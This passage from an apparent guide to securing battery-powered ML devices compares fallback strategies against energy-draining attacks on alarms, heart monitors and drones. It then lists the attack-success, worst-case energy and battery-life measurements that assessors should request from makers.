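| Burglar alarm | Sleep until the allowance resets | Use only the motion sensor and warn the owner | Cause false alarms until the owner ignores them |
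| Heart monitor | Stop without telling the patient | Analyse the signal less often, store the rest and warn the patient | Delay the detection of a problem |
| Drone | Wait in the air for a late answer | Slow down, then land using a reserved part of the battery | Force it to land where they can take it |

Running low on energy early is suspicious, so the alarm should report it while it can still send a message. A basic motion sensor can't distinguish a burglar from a cat, but it uses very little power and can run all night.

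A heart monitor can often delay its analysis. Storing the signal may use much less energy than running the model, and a doctor or a phone can analyse it later. This would be a poor fallback for a device that has to warn of an emergency within seconds.

The drone in the earlier example needs a time limit for inference rather than an energy allowance, because turning off the computer would save only 5% of the power and leave the drone unable to see. At 10 metres a second, a drone that waits 100 milliseconds before reacting to a missing answer travels one metre in that time.

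### What an assessor should measure

An assessor should ask the maker for three measurements, all taken on the finished device with its protections switched on.

The maker should report how often an attack succeeds within stated query budgets, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, along with the perturbation limit, whether the attacker sees scores, and whether any wrong label counts as success. The attacks tested should include one designed to counter the device's defences and one that uses a surrogate model. Costa and Pinto's 8-bit CIFAR-10 model would have looked much safer if they had tested only direct score-based attacks. The maker should also report accuracy on ordinary inputs, alongside that of an undefended model of the same design.

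The maker should measure the worst-case energy per query at the battery, so that the figure includes waking up, sensing and transmitting. The maker should search for inputs that use the most energy, and say whether the figure is a proven maximum or only the highest value found. Gu, Gao and colleagues also recommend giving the ordinary energy use and a count of the work done, such as tokens written or boxes compared, because times and energy readings differ between chips. An increase from 1 to 10 millijoules is proportionally larger than one from 1 to 2 joules, but it drains the battery far less.

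**Battery life under sustained querying.** The tester should send both ordinary and expensive inputs as fast as the real sensor or radio accepts them, until the battery runs out. The maker should report the battery life and the share of that time in which the device kept working. A camera that lasts 85 days under attack but stops monitoring for 23 hours of each day fails the test.
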